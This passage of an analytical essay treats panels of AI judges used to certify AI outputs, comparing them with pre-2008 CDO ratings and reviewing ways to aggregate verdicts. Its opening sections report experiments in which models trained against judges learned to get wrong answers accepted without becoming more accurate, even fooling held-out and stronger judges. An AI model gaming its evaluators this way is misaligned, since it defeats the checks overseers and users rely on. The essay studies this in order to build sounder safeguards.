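| Qwen3-4B (the judge used in training) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| All three | 44% | 55% |
| All three, if errors were independent | 24% | 47% |

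These figures come from the mildest of three training runs. Averaged across all three, the share of wrong answers that every judge accepted rose from 44% to 65%.

Training made the model's wrong answers more convincing to all three judges. It produced 255 wrong answers that all three newly accepted, and on 117 of those questions none of them had accepted the model's earlier answer. Yet the ratio of the joint failure rate to the rate expected if the judges erred independently fell from 1.8 before training to 1.2 afterwards. A developer who tracked only how far the judges' errors overlapped might have thought the panel was improving.

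Zhou next trained the model against the whole panel, counting an answer as accepted only if all three judges passed it. The share of wrong answers that passed rose from 41.2% to 73.3%, again with no gain in accuracy. Keeping one judge out of training was not an effective safeguard here. Qwen3-14B, a larger judge held out of training, accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%.

Changing the aggregation rule doesn't solve this problem. Zhou assumes that the more plausible an answer looks, the more likely each judge is to accept it. Once a wrong answer looks plausible enough for every judge to accept, it passes under unanimity, majority, or any other rule in which an extra acceptance never counts against an answer.

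The damage depends on how often the system is wrong, because the gap between the judge's pass rate and true accuracy can't exceed the system's error rate. When Zhou let the model reason, its accuracy was 84% and the gap was 9 points, compared with 74 points without reasoning. When Zhou repeated the training with a Gemma model as both student and judge, the effect appeared in only three of five runs. But a certificate allows few errors. A system that is wrong 5% of the time could still reach ten times a 0.5% limit if the judge passed every error.

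### Longer training and stronger judges

Training against judges can work well at first. In Rentschler and Roberts (2026), *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, a model that judged its own answers improved from about 30% to over 90% on school maths, almost as fast as a model trained with the correct answers. With much longer training, the self-judging model's accuracy collapsed while its reward kept rising. Averaging four evaluators from different developers made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed. Giving the evaluator the correct answer on just 1% of the questions largely prevented the collapse.

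A model in training takes longer to learn to fool a stronger judge. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on maths against one judge at a time. For the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, the share of wrong answers that judges from one family passed rose from 45% to 99% with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, from 27% to 86% with a 3-billion one, and from 16% to 47% with a 7-billion one. Judges of similar size from two other families ended much higher, at 76% and 89%, so size alone is a poor guide to how easily a judge can be fooled.

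Accuracy did not rise by more than 4 points in any of Wang's 12 combinations of model and judge. One solution that the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted was correct until its last line, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41.

Deception that works on one judge can also work on stronger ones. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that models trained against a small reasoning judge scored well with larger judges by deceiving them too. All these experiments trained fairly small models, so the rates they found don't carry over to today's leading systems. But they show that a panel's record on ordinary outputs can't be used to certify a system trained against that panel or similar judges.

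### Issuers had the agencies' software

Banks could shape CDOs in much the same way. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) reports that the agencies gave banks free access to their rating software. A bank could try different pools and tranche sizes, and it often knew the model's likely result before asking for a rating. If two pools were equally risky but the model missed some of the risk in one, that pool could support a larger AAA tranche, so the bank had a reason to choose it.

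Issuers with access to the rating software can exploit errors in the model. Griffin and Tang studied 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, using data from a rating agency that later work identifies as Standard & Poor's. They found that the agency also often departed from its model. For each pool, the model estimated the level of losses that the pool would exceed only as rarely as an AAA rating allows. If that level was 30%, the model supported an AAA tranche of 70%.

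The agency's model supported an average AAA share of 63.4%, but the actual share averaged 75.5%, or 12.1 percentage points more. The agency went above its model for 84% of the CDOs, and it added the most where the model supported the smallest AAA share. It added 26.8 points to the model's 42.6% in the fifth of CDOs with the smallest supported share, and almost nothing in the fifth with the largest.

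The agencies said that they also considered matters outside the model, such as the manager's experience and any insurance, but Griffin and Tang found that these explained almost none of the differences. CDOs with larger additions also suffered worse downgrades by July 2009, even after the researchers allowed for the type of CDO and the year of issue. Those CDOs should have held up better if the additions had reflected real strengths. An unmeasured factor could still explain part of the pattern.

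The agency also relaxed the standard it fed into the model. Of the AAA tranches closed before April 2007, only 1.4% met its published limit on the probability of default for an AAA rating (1.3% in the working paper's detailed breakdown). The published version, Griffin and Tang (2012), reports that 91.2% met only the limit for AA. The relaxed standard enlarged the average AAA share by about 2.7 points, less than the additions did. When both departures are taken into account, the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for a BBB rating.

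Model error added to this. Luo and colleagues' frailty model, described earlier, implied that the agency's own calculation made AAA tranches too large by about 12% of the pool. Their sample was smaller and earlier, so the figures can't simply be added, but the two kinds of error seem to have been similar in size. A better estimate of correlation can correct the model, but it won't stop an agency from overriding the result. To detect overrides, an outsider has to compare the model's output with the final rating.

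The agency's staff produced less favourable figures when they weren't dealing with the banks. Griffin and Tang (2011), in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, compared the division that assigned ratings with the one that monitored CDOs afterwards using the same model. They report that in 355 CDOs that the monitoring division reviewed within 180 days, it put default correlation 14.9% higher on average, and that larger increases preceded worse downgrades. Neither changes in the pools, nor the delay between the reports, nor the 2007 crisis explained the difference.

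### When two agencies agree

Investors paid more for CDOs with ratings from two agencies, as if the ratings were independent opinions. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) tested two explanations of how competition between agencies might have weakened the ratings. In rating shopping, each agency keeps to its standards and the bank picks the most generous agency. In rating catering, an agency lowers its standards to keep the bank's business.

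When Moody's and Standard & Poor's both rated a tranche and at least one of them gave it AAA, they agreed on AAA for 96.3% of the capital. But in 716 CDOs with detailed data from both agencies, their assumed default correlations differed by 57.2% on average and their assumed default probabilities by 30.3%. Under a common model, these differences would have changed the size of the AAA tranche by 10.5%.

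When the agencies' models disagreed, the agency with the stricter model raised the amount it rated AAA. If Moody's model supported 10% more AAA than Standard & Poor's model, Standard & Poor's allowed about 7% more than its own model supported. In the opposite case, Moody's allowed about 3.5% more. These estimates only approximate how the agencies influenced each other. But AAA tranches with both ratings also defaulted more often than those with only one, which is hard to explain if the second rating was an independent check.

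Eric Kolchinsky, a former Moody's manager, told the US commission that investigated the crisis about this pressure. He said he had managed to refuse only one questionable deal while running a CDO group. The banker took that deal to another agency and got the two AAA ratings he wanted.

In its 2011 report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found evidence that Moody's and Standard & Poor's had used models with too little data on high-risk mortgages. It also found evidence that competition for market share and the wish to accommodate the bankers who brought in business had affected their ratings.

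The agencies later acknowledged some of this in settlements with the US Department of Justice and groups of states. Standard & Poor's agreed in 2015 to pay $1.375 billion and acknowledged that its business relationships with issuers had influenced decisions about updating its CDO model. Moody's agreed in 2017 to pay almost $864 million. It acknowledged that it had rated some securities by a more lenient standard than its published one, without telling the public.

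### Developers who choose their own judges

A developer that certifies its own system has even more control over the verdict than a bank had over a credit rating. It chooses the judges, writes their prompts, sets the aggregation rule and pays for the verdicts. An AI judge has no market share to protect, so it won't favor the developer to keep its business, but the people who configure the judge can create the same bias by keeping whichever version gives the most favorable results.

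A developer can influence the result without intending to mislead anyone. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), the developer tuned a judge's prompt on 15 code repositories until its verdicts matched human labels 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 repositories, the same prompt matched only 51.9%. Tuning judges to agree with each other is also risky, because the panel then resembles two rating agencies that match each other's ratings. Developers who use the panel to protect their own product are also harmed by its mistakes, which gives them an incentive to make it accurate that the banks often lacked.

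Outside evaluators could limit this control, and two leading developers have given some of them more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November and covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares the evaluators' rights with those of the rating agencies before the crisis.

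| Arrangement | Who may publish | What the company may withhold or delay |
|---|---|---|
| Rating agencies before 2008 | The agency, if the bank kept it on the deal | The bank could pay a small fee to drop an agency and keep its opinion private |
| Anthropic and METR | METR, without a veto by Anthropic | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Anthropic and its other evaluators | The evaluators, with more limited rights than METR | Varies, and access is also narrower |
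| OpenAI and its four assessors | Each assessor independently, within an agreed scope | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

METR's right to publish an unfavourable report on Anthropic removes one of the main advantages that banks had with rating agencies. A bank that disliked an agency's opinion could keep it from being published and try another agency. Delays may matter more for AI than they did for CDOs, because a developer may replace a model within months, and a late report could describe a system that few people still use.

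The company being judged still decides which assessors to admit. Anthropic compares METR's staff to resident bank examiners, but METR's access depends on an agreement with Anthropic, whereas a bank can't choose its examiner. OpenAI's assessors also work within a scope that OpenAI has to accept, so they could leave a problem outside it unexamined even if they are allowed to publish everything they find.

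These arrangements cover the companies' models and safety practices more broadly, and an evaluator needs more than the right to publish to check a panel's certificate. To detect departures like those Griffin and Tang found, it would need the final pass rate, every judge's verdicts and the rule the developer fixed in advance. To detect the effect of selection, it would also need to know how many candidates the system generated for each task and whether the system had trained against the judges. It should then label a sample of the outputs the system submitted, because a sample taken before selection would miss most of that effect.

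## Reducing the errors that judges share

A developer whose judges make errors on the same outputs can combine their verdicts differently, replace some of the judges, or give the panel new evidence. Combining the verdicts differently is the easiest change because it reuses verdicts the developer already has, but it can't distinguish a bad output from a good one that received the same verdicts.

### Combining the verdicts better

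Majority voting gives every judge the same weight, however often that judge is wrong. The usual remedy is Dawid-Skene estimation, which A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published in 1979. It estimates the judges' error rates and the right verdicts together, without trusted labels. It starts by treating the majority verdict as correct and counting how often each judge disagrees with it, separately for outputs the majority called good and those it called bad. It then gives more weight to judges that disagree less often, recalculates the probability that each output is good, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. A judge estimated to be right 90% of the time gets 5.4 times the weight of one estimated to be right 60% of the time.

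The recalculation multiplies the judges' probabilities, which assumes that their errors are independent among good outputs and among bad ones. Suppose three judges always give the same verdict and are right 70% of the time, while two others are each right 80% of the time and err independently of each other and of the three. The three identical judges always form the majority, so the method starts by estimating that they are never wrong and that the two better judges are right only 62% of the time. Later rounds can't correct these estimates. The panel is therefore right 70% of the time, although a vote that counted the three as one judge would be right 86% of the time.

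Results on real judges vary widely. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) compared Dawid-Skene with majority voting on six sets of yes-or-no and preference questions. Dawid-Skene was 10.5 percentage points more accurate on a set about summaries, but 15 points less accurate on two sets about chatbot replies.

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, drop the assumption of independence. The Ising model comes from physics, where it describes how neighbouring magnets align. Here, *J*ⱼ is 1 if judge *j* votes yes and 0 if it votes no, and the model is

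log P(votes | truth) = constant + Σⱼ *h*ⱼ*J*ⱼ + Σⱼ﹤ₖ *W*ⱼₖ*J*ⱼ*J*ₖ

The term *h*ⱼ is judge *j*'s own leaning towards yes, which depends on the truth. The coupling *W*ⱼₖ is positive if judges *j* and *k* tend to vote yes together and negative if they tend not to. If the couplings don't depend on the truth, they cancel when we compare the two possible answers, and the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights that allow for the overlap between judges. If the couplings do depend on the truth, the best rule must also consider which judges voted yes together.

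In an extreme case, only the way judges' votes vary together indicates the right answer. Balasubramanian and colleagues give an example with three judges, two of whom tend to agree when the right answer is no and disagree when it is yes. For illustration, suppose these two judges each accept half of the good outputs and half of the bad ones, so neither vote alone helps tell them apart. Suppose also that the two judges agree on 90% of bad outputs but only 10% of good ones. If half of all outputs are bad and the third judge's vote is uninformative, an output that both judges accept is 90% likely to be bad, yet a majority vote would accept it.

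They also prove a version for large panels. Each judge again votes yes half the time whatever the truth is, but the judges mostly vote alike when the answer is yes and split about evenly when it is no. A rule that assumes independence can do no better than always guessing the more common answer, however many judges there are, but one that uses the size of the majority becomes almost perfect as the panel grows. The proof shows how much information a vote count can lose, but real judges are rarely this uninformative on their own.

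In the practical test, ten judges, including Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, decided whether passages answered questions, comments were toxic, and news summaries were correct. The researchers fitted each method on 1,000 to 3,000 items per task without using labels.

| Method | Relevance | Toxicity | Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80.4% | 69.5% | 56.1% |
| Weighted vote, assuming independence | 82.0% | 69.4% | 73.7% |
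| Ising, same couplings for both answers | 89.9% | 78.0% | 80.6% |
| Ising, separate couplings | 91.2% | 79.2% | 80.1% |

Modelling the dependence between judges produced nearly all the improvement over majority voting on relevance and toxicity, but on summarization most of the improvement came from weighting the judges. About half the summaries were correct and the majority vote was barely better than a coin toss, so some judges were probably very weak or leaned heavily towards one answer. With ten judges, separate couplings require 110 estimates in addition to the share of yes answers. This may be why they did slightly worse on summarization, which had the fewest items. The results don't show how well the best single judge did, so a developer can't tell whether running all ten was worthwhile.

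### Removing a shared preference or a wild score

CARE, by Zhao and colleagues, addresses judges that reward the same irrelevant feature, such as length. It treats each judge's score as a mixture of the output's true quality, other hidden factors that influence several judges, and links between particular judges. It separates these parts by analysing how the scores vary together. It assumes that the factor with the strongest effect on the judges is quality, and treats the others as confounders, or influences unrelated to quality. On a set of peer reviews, for example, one confounder had a correlation of 0.49 with review length.

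The tests used 11 to 20 fairly small judges. CARE had the smallest average error on all six sets with numerical scores. The headline reduction of 26.8% compares it with majority voting on one set, where averaging the scores also did much better than majority voting. Compared with the best alternative on each set, CARE reduced the error by 3% to 25%. On the six yes-or-no and preference sets, one version of CARE beat majority voting on all six, by 3 to 21 points, while another lost to it on three.

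CARE works only if quality is the strongest factor the judges' scores share. If the judges all reward length more consistently than correctness, CARE will treat length as quality and remove the wrong factor. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking the factor chosen as quality against a small sample that people have rated. In their test with worthless answers, CARE's protection was uneven. Majority voting accepted an answer containing only the phrase "Thought process:" 67% of the time, while CARE never did. But CARE still accepted a step-by-step prompt as an answer 39% of the time, compared with 57% for majority voting.

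*ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) deals with judges that occasionally produce wild scores. If three judges score an answer 4, 4 and 0, and the zero only means that a program couldn't read the third judge's reply, the average is 2.7 but the median is still 4. For judges that score several qualities at once, *ROPOLL* replaces the average with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' sets of scores. This can limit the effect of a judge whose scores look plausible one by one but are very unusual in combination.

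When the researchers replaced 30% of the scores with extreme values, the geometric median reduced one three-judge panel's error by about 19% compared with averaging. Without added corruption, it increased the error, typically by about 1% and at most by 6.4%. In practice, unreadable replies were much rarer than 30%, at 0.6% on one test set and 3.4% on another, although the smallest judge produced them 33% of the time on the second set.

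A robust centre, such as the geometric median, protects against a minority of bad scores, but a shared error affects most or all of the panel. If two of three judges overrate an answer in the same way, the geometric median overrates it too. Using the geometric median also changes nothing when judges only accept or reject, because the median of their verdicts is already the majority verdict.

### Why Kohli found so little improvement

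Kohli tested several aggregation rules on the nine-judge panel and compared their accuracy with what the panel would have achieved if its judges erred independently.

| Method | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid-Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Weighting by accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| If errors were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

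Dawid-Skene closed about 11% of the gap on AlphaNLI, the best result among these methods. Kohli also tried a method from portfolio theory, which investors use to avoid holding assets that fall together. The method gives less weight to judges whose errors overlap. It closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than majority voting on AlphaNLI, so Kohli classed it as unstable.

These results look much worse than the Ising model's partly because Kohli compared them with what independent judges would achieve, a far more demanding standard than majority voting. But Dawid-Skene also did worse when measured against majority voting. It removed 7% of the majority's errors on AlphaNLI, while the Ising model removed 55% on relevance and 32% on toxicity.

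Weighting by accuracy had almost no chance of helping Kohli's panel, because the judges' accuracies on MNLI ranged only from 64% to 72%. If each vote counts in proportion to accuracy, the four best judges together still have less weight than the five worst, so the weights could change the result only on the 11 tied items. Dawid-Skene assumes independence, so Balasubramanian and colleagues would predict its poor performance with correlated judges. Kohli's test therefore provides little evidence about methods that model the dependence in detail.

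Kohli argues that CARE would face the same limit, because judges from the same family were only slightly more correlated than judges from different families. That argument isn't convincing, since CARE searches for any influence that judges share, not only influences within a family. Running CARE or the Ising model on Kohli's verdicts would be the obvious way to settle how far the results conflict, but nobody has done so yet.

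Kohli is probably right about the errors that matter most for a certificate. A rule that uses only the verdicts can't distinguish the MNLI items that the panel unanimously mislabelled from those on which the same unanimous label was right. Better aggregation can recover information that a simple vote discards, but mostly on outputs where the judges disagree.

### Choosing judges for the errors they catch

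Turkmen and colleagues prove that if judges err independently, the best panel of a given size consists of the most accurate judges. For correlated judges, they start with the most accurate one and repeatedly add the one whose answers give the most new information about the truth. This method reduced the error on medical questions from 17.0% to 16.3%.

The difference came from the third choice onwards. Selection by accuracy took four OpenAI models in a row. Selection by information took two OpenAI models, then Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The last three were 73% to 77% accurate on their own, compared with 83% for the best model, but their errors overlapped less with those of the first two.

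A rule that penalised any overlap in the models' answers did worse than either. It added Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-nano straight after the best model, although both were only 66% to 67% accurate, and its error levelled off at about 17.3%. On a general-knowledge test, all 13 models together had an error of about 17.1%, compared with 14.1% for six well-chosen models. Thirteen models can produce 8,192 patterns of answers, and the researchers had only 8,000 questions from which to learn what each pattern meant.

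The best choice of judges also depends on how the panel combines their votes. Suppose judge A passes 50 of 1,000 bad outputs. Judge B passes 60, including 30 that A also passes, and judge C passes 150, including only 10 that A also passes. If approval must be unanimous, A and B together pass 30 bad outputs, while A and C pass 10, so C is the better addition to A even though it passes more bad outputs than B. But C may also reject many good outputs, and under a unanimous rule one rejection is enough to block an output. In a larger panel that votes by majority, each of C's 150 mistaken approvals counts as a vote for passing a bad output.

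The developer should choose the panel using one set of labelled outputs and test it on another. Nine candidate judges can form 84 different panels of three, and the panel that scores best on the first set probably does so partly by chance.

Knowing which company made each judge helps predict which judges will overlap, but it can't replace measuring the overlap. Among the ten judges in the Ising study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had the strongest coupling on all three tasks. On toxicity, couplings within a family averaged 0.44 to 0.57, compared with 0.30 across families. On summarization, however, the two DeepSeek models were slightly less coupled than the average pair from different families.

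Some panel designs limit how strongly the judges' errors can correlate. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a panel that approves changes AI agents propose to cloud systems, such as deleting old backups. The panel admits a judge only if its error correlation with every judge already chosen is below a cap, which is lower for riskier changes. It also assigns the judges different specialist roles and lets some of them veto a change.

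In a test on synthetic scenarios, the diverse panel approved 0.3% of unsafe changes, or about two in 600 trials. The model that proposed the change approved 18.5% when it checked its own work, and a panel drawn from one model family approved 21.0%. The comparison with the single-family panel exaggerates the value of diversity, because that panel used only a compact model while the diverse one included two leading models. The full system approved 6.9% without the diversity requirements and 14.8% with generic instructions instead of specialist roles, so the judges' instructions mattered at least as much as who made the judges.

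A cap on the correlation between judges is reliable only if the correlations are estimated accurately. He and Yu estimated theirs from 100 scenarios across three fields, and only 30 of the scenarios were unsafe. With about 33 scenarios per field, two independent judges can easily show a correlation of 0.2 by chance. When He and Yu simulated stronger dependence, the share of unsafe changes approved rose from 0.1% at a correlation of zero to 2.6% at 0.75 and 8.4% when the judges always failed together. Even with precise estimates, a cap on pairwise correlations can't rule out a small shared blind spot, as the earlier examples showed.

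### Giving factuality judges a reference

Giving the panel new evidence can reveal errors that another judge might share. For factual claims, the evidence can be a trusted document. This is like checking the borrowers' incomes instead of paying a second rating agency to study the same loan data.

*JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, August 2026) tested this with three small judges: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B. The judges had to accept or reject short claims without looking anything up. The researchers took true claims from FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark, and made false versions by changing a number, a name or another attribute. For each kind of change, they used 300 true claims and 300 false ones.

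They measured false consensus, which occurs when all the judges accept the same false claim, in two ways. One is the error correlation between judges on false claims only. The other, called lift, compares how often all the judges fail with how often they would if they erred independently:

lift = share of false claims that all judges accept / product of the judges' separate false-acceptance rates

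| What the researchers changed | Error correlation on false claims | False claims all three accepted | Lift | All three accepted, with references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 0.402 | 15.9% | 3.1 | 0% |
| Name | 0.368 | 3.1% | 18.1 | 0% |
| Attribute | 0.263 | 0.3% | 54.6 | Not reported |

Lift is easy to misread because it can be very large when failures are rare. The lift of 54.6 for attributes comes from a single claim out of 296. Claims about numbers had the lowest lift but were by far the most dangerous, since the panel unanimously accepted about one in six of the false ones.

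Apart from the correlations, the table covers only false claims that another model, GPT-4o, correctly rejected. This filter removes claims that may be too obscure for any model, but it also removes likely shared blind spots. GPT-4o missed 86 of the 300 false number claims. When Zhou and Lin included them, the judges unanimously accepted about 20%.

A common way to save money is to check only the outputs on which judges disagree. This can't catch false consensus, and in Zhou and Lin's test it left the 20% false-consensus rate unchanged. When the same judges received trusted references, they no longer unanimously accepted any of the false claims. With 214 number claims and 286 name claims, the 95% upper bounds on the remaining rate are about 1.4% and 1.0%, respectively. The references also increased the share of true number claims that a majority of judges accepted, from 58% to 100%.

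This was close to a best case, because each false claim differed from a true one by a single detail that the reference directly contradicted. SciFact, a set of scientific claims, is a harder test because its evidence comes from published abstracts. Without references, all three judges accepted the same 10 of 190 false claims, and with references there was no false claim that all three accepted. The judges' remaining individual errors were still correlated, at 0.25 when the judges read selected passages and 0.11 when they read full abstracts.

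Larger judges also needed references. A panel with two models of about 70 billion parameters and one of 27 billion unanimously accepted 21 of the 190 claims, twice as many as the small panel did. When the researchers gave the larger panel full abstracts for every claim its majority had accepted, the number of false claims accepted by a majority fell from 44 to 2.

### When the new evidence fails too

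References help only if they contain the relevant facts. Zhou and Lin also used a simple keyword search, which found relevant evidence for only 30% to 44% of the false SciFact claims. The panel still accepted fewer false claims (about 2%, down from 21%), largely because the judges rejected claims they couldn't confirm. As a result, it also accepted fewer true claims (around 30%, down from 60%).

A reference can even introduce an error. In one test, the false claims contradicted themselves, so a careful reader could reject them without evidence. The panel accepted 1.3% of these claims when it had no references and 13.8% when it had a reference for every claim. The judges had apparently compared the claims with the reference and overlooked the contradiction. Zhou and Lin avoid this by giving references only for claims that the panel has already accepted. A reference can then only overturn an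 acceptance, so it can't increase the number of false claims that pass.

The developer has to measure a new check on the bad outputs that the panel accepts. Suppose the judges all accept the same 3% of bad outputs, and a check misses 20% of bad outputs overall. If the check's errors are unrelated to the judges', the combined system passes 0.6% of bad outputs. If the check misses 80% of the bad outputs that the judges accept, the system passes 2.4%, and the check adds very little even though its overall miss rate is still 20%.

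Executable tests provide different evidence from a judge's opinion because they check what the program does when it runs. They improved Shu's panel, but someone has to write them. Many models misread the specification in the circle example from Ron and colleagues. Such a model would write tests that expect the wrong circle, and a program with the same mistake would pass them. A person, or a model that hasn't seen the program, is less likely to repeat its mistakes when writing tests, but an ambiguous specification can mislead either one.

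Simple rules can add information as well. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o write 30 small programs that scored answers for features such as structure and relevance. After they added the eight most useful programs to the panel, CARE's error was 15.2% lower than that of majority voting. These programs always give the same answer the same score, but they may share some of GPT-4o's blind spots. The fixed rules in He and Yu's study approved 34.7% of the unsafe changes because many dangers depended on circumstances that the rules didn't cover. Such rules may still be worth adding to a panel if they catch what the judges miss.

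A proof checker such as Lean is much stricter. It verifies every step of a proof, so a convincing but invalid argument can't pass. Errors can still enter when someone translates the original question into the checker's formal language. If the translation leaves out a condition, the checker will correctly verify a proof of the wrong statement. A panel of AI judges that compares the translation with the original question may share the translator's misunderstanding, so people should check the translation when it matters. Proof checkers can't be used for most of what AI judges evaluate, including summaries and advice, because there is no formal statement to prove.

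Human reviewers have knowledge and experience that the judges lack, but they can make some of the same errors. People also disagreed about many of the MNLI items that all of Kohli's judges got wrong. A reviewer should therefore see the source material and reach a verdict before seeing the panel's. The developer may need a specialist to find subtle faults, since several hurried generalists can all miss the same one.

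Reviewing a sample mainly measures errors and removes very few of them. If a panel passes 10,000 outputs and 33 are bad, a random sample of 300 will contain one bad output on average, with a 37% chance of containing none. Removing that one output leaves about 32 bad ones among the 9,700 that weren't reviewed. The benefit comes when the reviewer works out why the judges missed it and the developer adds a test or a reference that catches similar cases. AI labels can't replace much of this human work, because of the limit on savings described earlier.

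### The remedies compared

| Remedy | What it needs | What it gained | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dawid-Skene | Verdicts from several judges, no labels | Between 15 points less and 10.5 points more accurate than majority voting | Judges that err together appear accurate |
| Ising model | At least 1,000 unlabelled outputs in the ten-judge tests | 7 to 10 points over weighting that assumes independence | Bad outputs whose verdicts look like those of good ones |
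| CARE | Scores from many judges, with quality as their strongest shared influence | 3% to 25% less error than the best alternative on scoring tasks | A shared preference stronger than quality |
| RoPoLL | Numerical scores and a sound majority | About 19% less error than averaging, with 30% of scores corrupted | Errors that most judges share |
| Selecting judges by new information | Labelled outputs, with a separate set for the final measurement | Error of 16.3% instead of 17.0% on medical questions | Too few labels, or no available judge that catches the shared errors |
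| Cap on pairwise correlation | Labelled outputs from each field | With other diversity rules, unsafe approvals of 0.3% instead of 6.9% | Noisy estimates, and blind spots too small to show in pairs |
| Trusted references | A correct document that covers the claim | Unanimous false acceptances from 15.9% and 3.1% to none observed | Missing evidence, and faults the document doesn't address |
| Executable tests | A program to run and a correct specification | Accuracy of 84.3% instead of 82.4% when tests replaced one judge | Tests that repeat the program's misreading |
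| Proof checkers | A formal statement and proof | Rejection of every invalid step | A formal statement that doesn't match the question |
| Sampled human review | Qualified people, source material and a random sample | An estimate of the remaining errors, and examples to learn from | Rare faults, and faults that also fool people |

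## Issuing the certificate, watching it and withdrawing it

A developer who has measured a panel, stress-tested the estimate and improved the judges still has to tell users how far they can trust the outputs it passes. Rating agencies did this with a single grade, which they corrected late. A certificate for AI outputs needs more detail, and the developer needs to set the rules for withdrawing it before anything goes wrong.

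### What a single grade leaves out

A credit rating measures how much investors can expect a security to pay, but not when it is likely to fail. Coval and colleagues compare two securities that could have the same rating. The first is a catastrophe bond, which an insurer issues and which stops paying after a disaster such as a hurricane. Its failures have little to do with the rest of the economy, so investors can offset them with other assets. The second pays $1 if the stock market is above a chosen level on a set date, and nothing otherwise. A bank can choose the level to match any rating, but this security always fails when investors' other holdings are doing badly. Senior CDO tranches resemble this second security because they lose money mainly in a general downturn.

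*CDOs and the Financial Crisis* (Wojtowicz, 2012) calculates how differently three securities with the same rating can behave. They are a company bond, a tranche of a CDO made of such bonds, and a tranche of a second CDO made of CDO tranches. All three are rated BBB- and have a 10% chance of default over ten years. If the bonds' default probability doubles to 20%, the probability rises to 45% for the first CDO's tranche and 81% for the second's.

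When the bonds fall by one grade, even the AAA tranches fall further, by three grades in the first CDO and seven in the second. These results come from a standard Gaussian copula, with all its assumptions taken as correct. Wojtowicz therefore concludes that even accurate ratings would not have made CDO tranches robust in a recession.

A panel's error rate has the same limitation. The joint failure rate measures how often all the judges are wrong about the same output, but not whether those failures cluster in time. Suppose two panels each pass 10,000 outputs a week, and on average 0.25% of those are bad. The first panel's misses are unrelated, so in about 95% of weeks it passes between 16 and 35 bad outputs. The second panel's misses all involve one kind of document, which arrives in bulk one week in 20. That panel passes 500 bad outputs in that week and none in the others.

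Both panels average 25 bad outputs a week, but a customer whose staff can correct 40 a week could cope only with the first. An eight-week test also has a 66% chance of finding nothing wrong with the second.

Mortgage securities failed together because they had so much in common. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, found that about 89% of the securities in asset-backed CDOs depended on housing, and that about three-quarters of the mortgages dated from 2005 and 2006. *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's report, compares such securities to slices of bread, because if one is mouldy, others probably are too. It also describes a mortgage security whose failure affected nine of Goldman Sachs's synthetic CDOs, because all nine contained bets on it. Similarly, a company that buys AI services from three suppliers gets little extra protection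 if all three use the same judges.

A developer can allow for some of this when calculating the confidence interval. The formula for the effective number of judges also works for outputs. If *n* bad outputs come in groups of *m*, and joint failures within a group have a correlation of *r*, then

effective number of bad outputs = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]

With 1,200 bad outputs, three from each of 400 customers, and a correlation of 0.1, the sample is worth 1,000 independent outputs.

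### A model certificate

The certificate below is for an invented panel that checks summaries of contracts.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Guarantee | At most 0.5% of passed summaries are bad, at 95% confidence |
| Definition of bad | Misstates a term of the contract or omits one of 12 listed terms |
| Aggregation rule | All nine judges must accept |
| Judges | Nine models from four vendors, three of them from the largest; exact versions and prompts attached |
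| Generator | Drafter 4.1, one summary per contract, not trained on these judges' verdicts |
| Population | English supply and service contracts of up to 60 pages, excluding construction |
| Sample | 12,000 random summaries from 400 customers, 1 September to 26 October 2026 |
| Labels | Two lawyers per summary, with a third to settle disagreements; 1,200 labelled bad |
| Joint failure rate on bad summaries | 24 of 1,200, or 2.0% (95% interval 1.2% to 3.1%, adjusted for customers) |
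| Good summaries passed | 90% |
| Bad share of what passes | 0.25% (0.15% to 0.38%) |
| Known shared blind spot | 15 of the 24 joint failures involved an amendment that replaced an earlier clause |
| Stress: joint failure rate doubled | Bad share 0.49% |
| Stress: largest vendor's judges pass every bad summary | Bad share 0.32% |
| Stress: next version of the generator | 18 joint failures in 450 bad summaries; bad share 0.28% |
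| Stress: planted errors | Panel rejected all 59 summaries with a wrong liability cap |
| Monitoring | Lawyers review 500 random passed summaries a week |
| Withdrawal | 12 bad summaries found in four weeks, or 25 in twelve |
| Issue and expiry | Issued 9 November 2026; expires 9 February 2027, or on any listed change |

If the joint failure rate doubled, the panel would only just stay within its limit. If the true rate were 3.1%, the top of the interval, doubling it would raise the bad share to 0.76%. A cautious customer might therefore ask for a larger sample or a looser guarantee.

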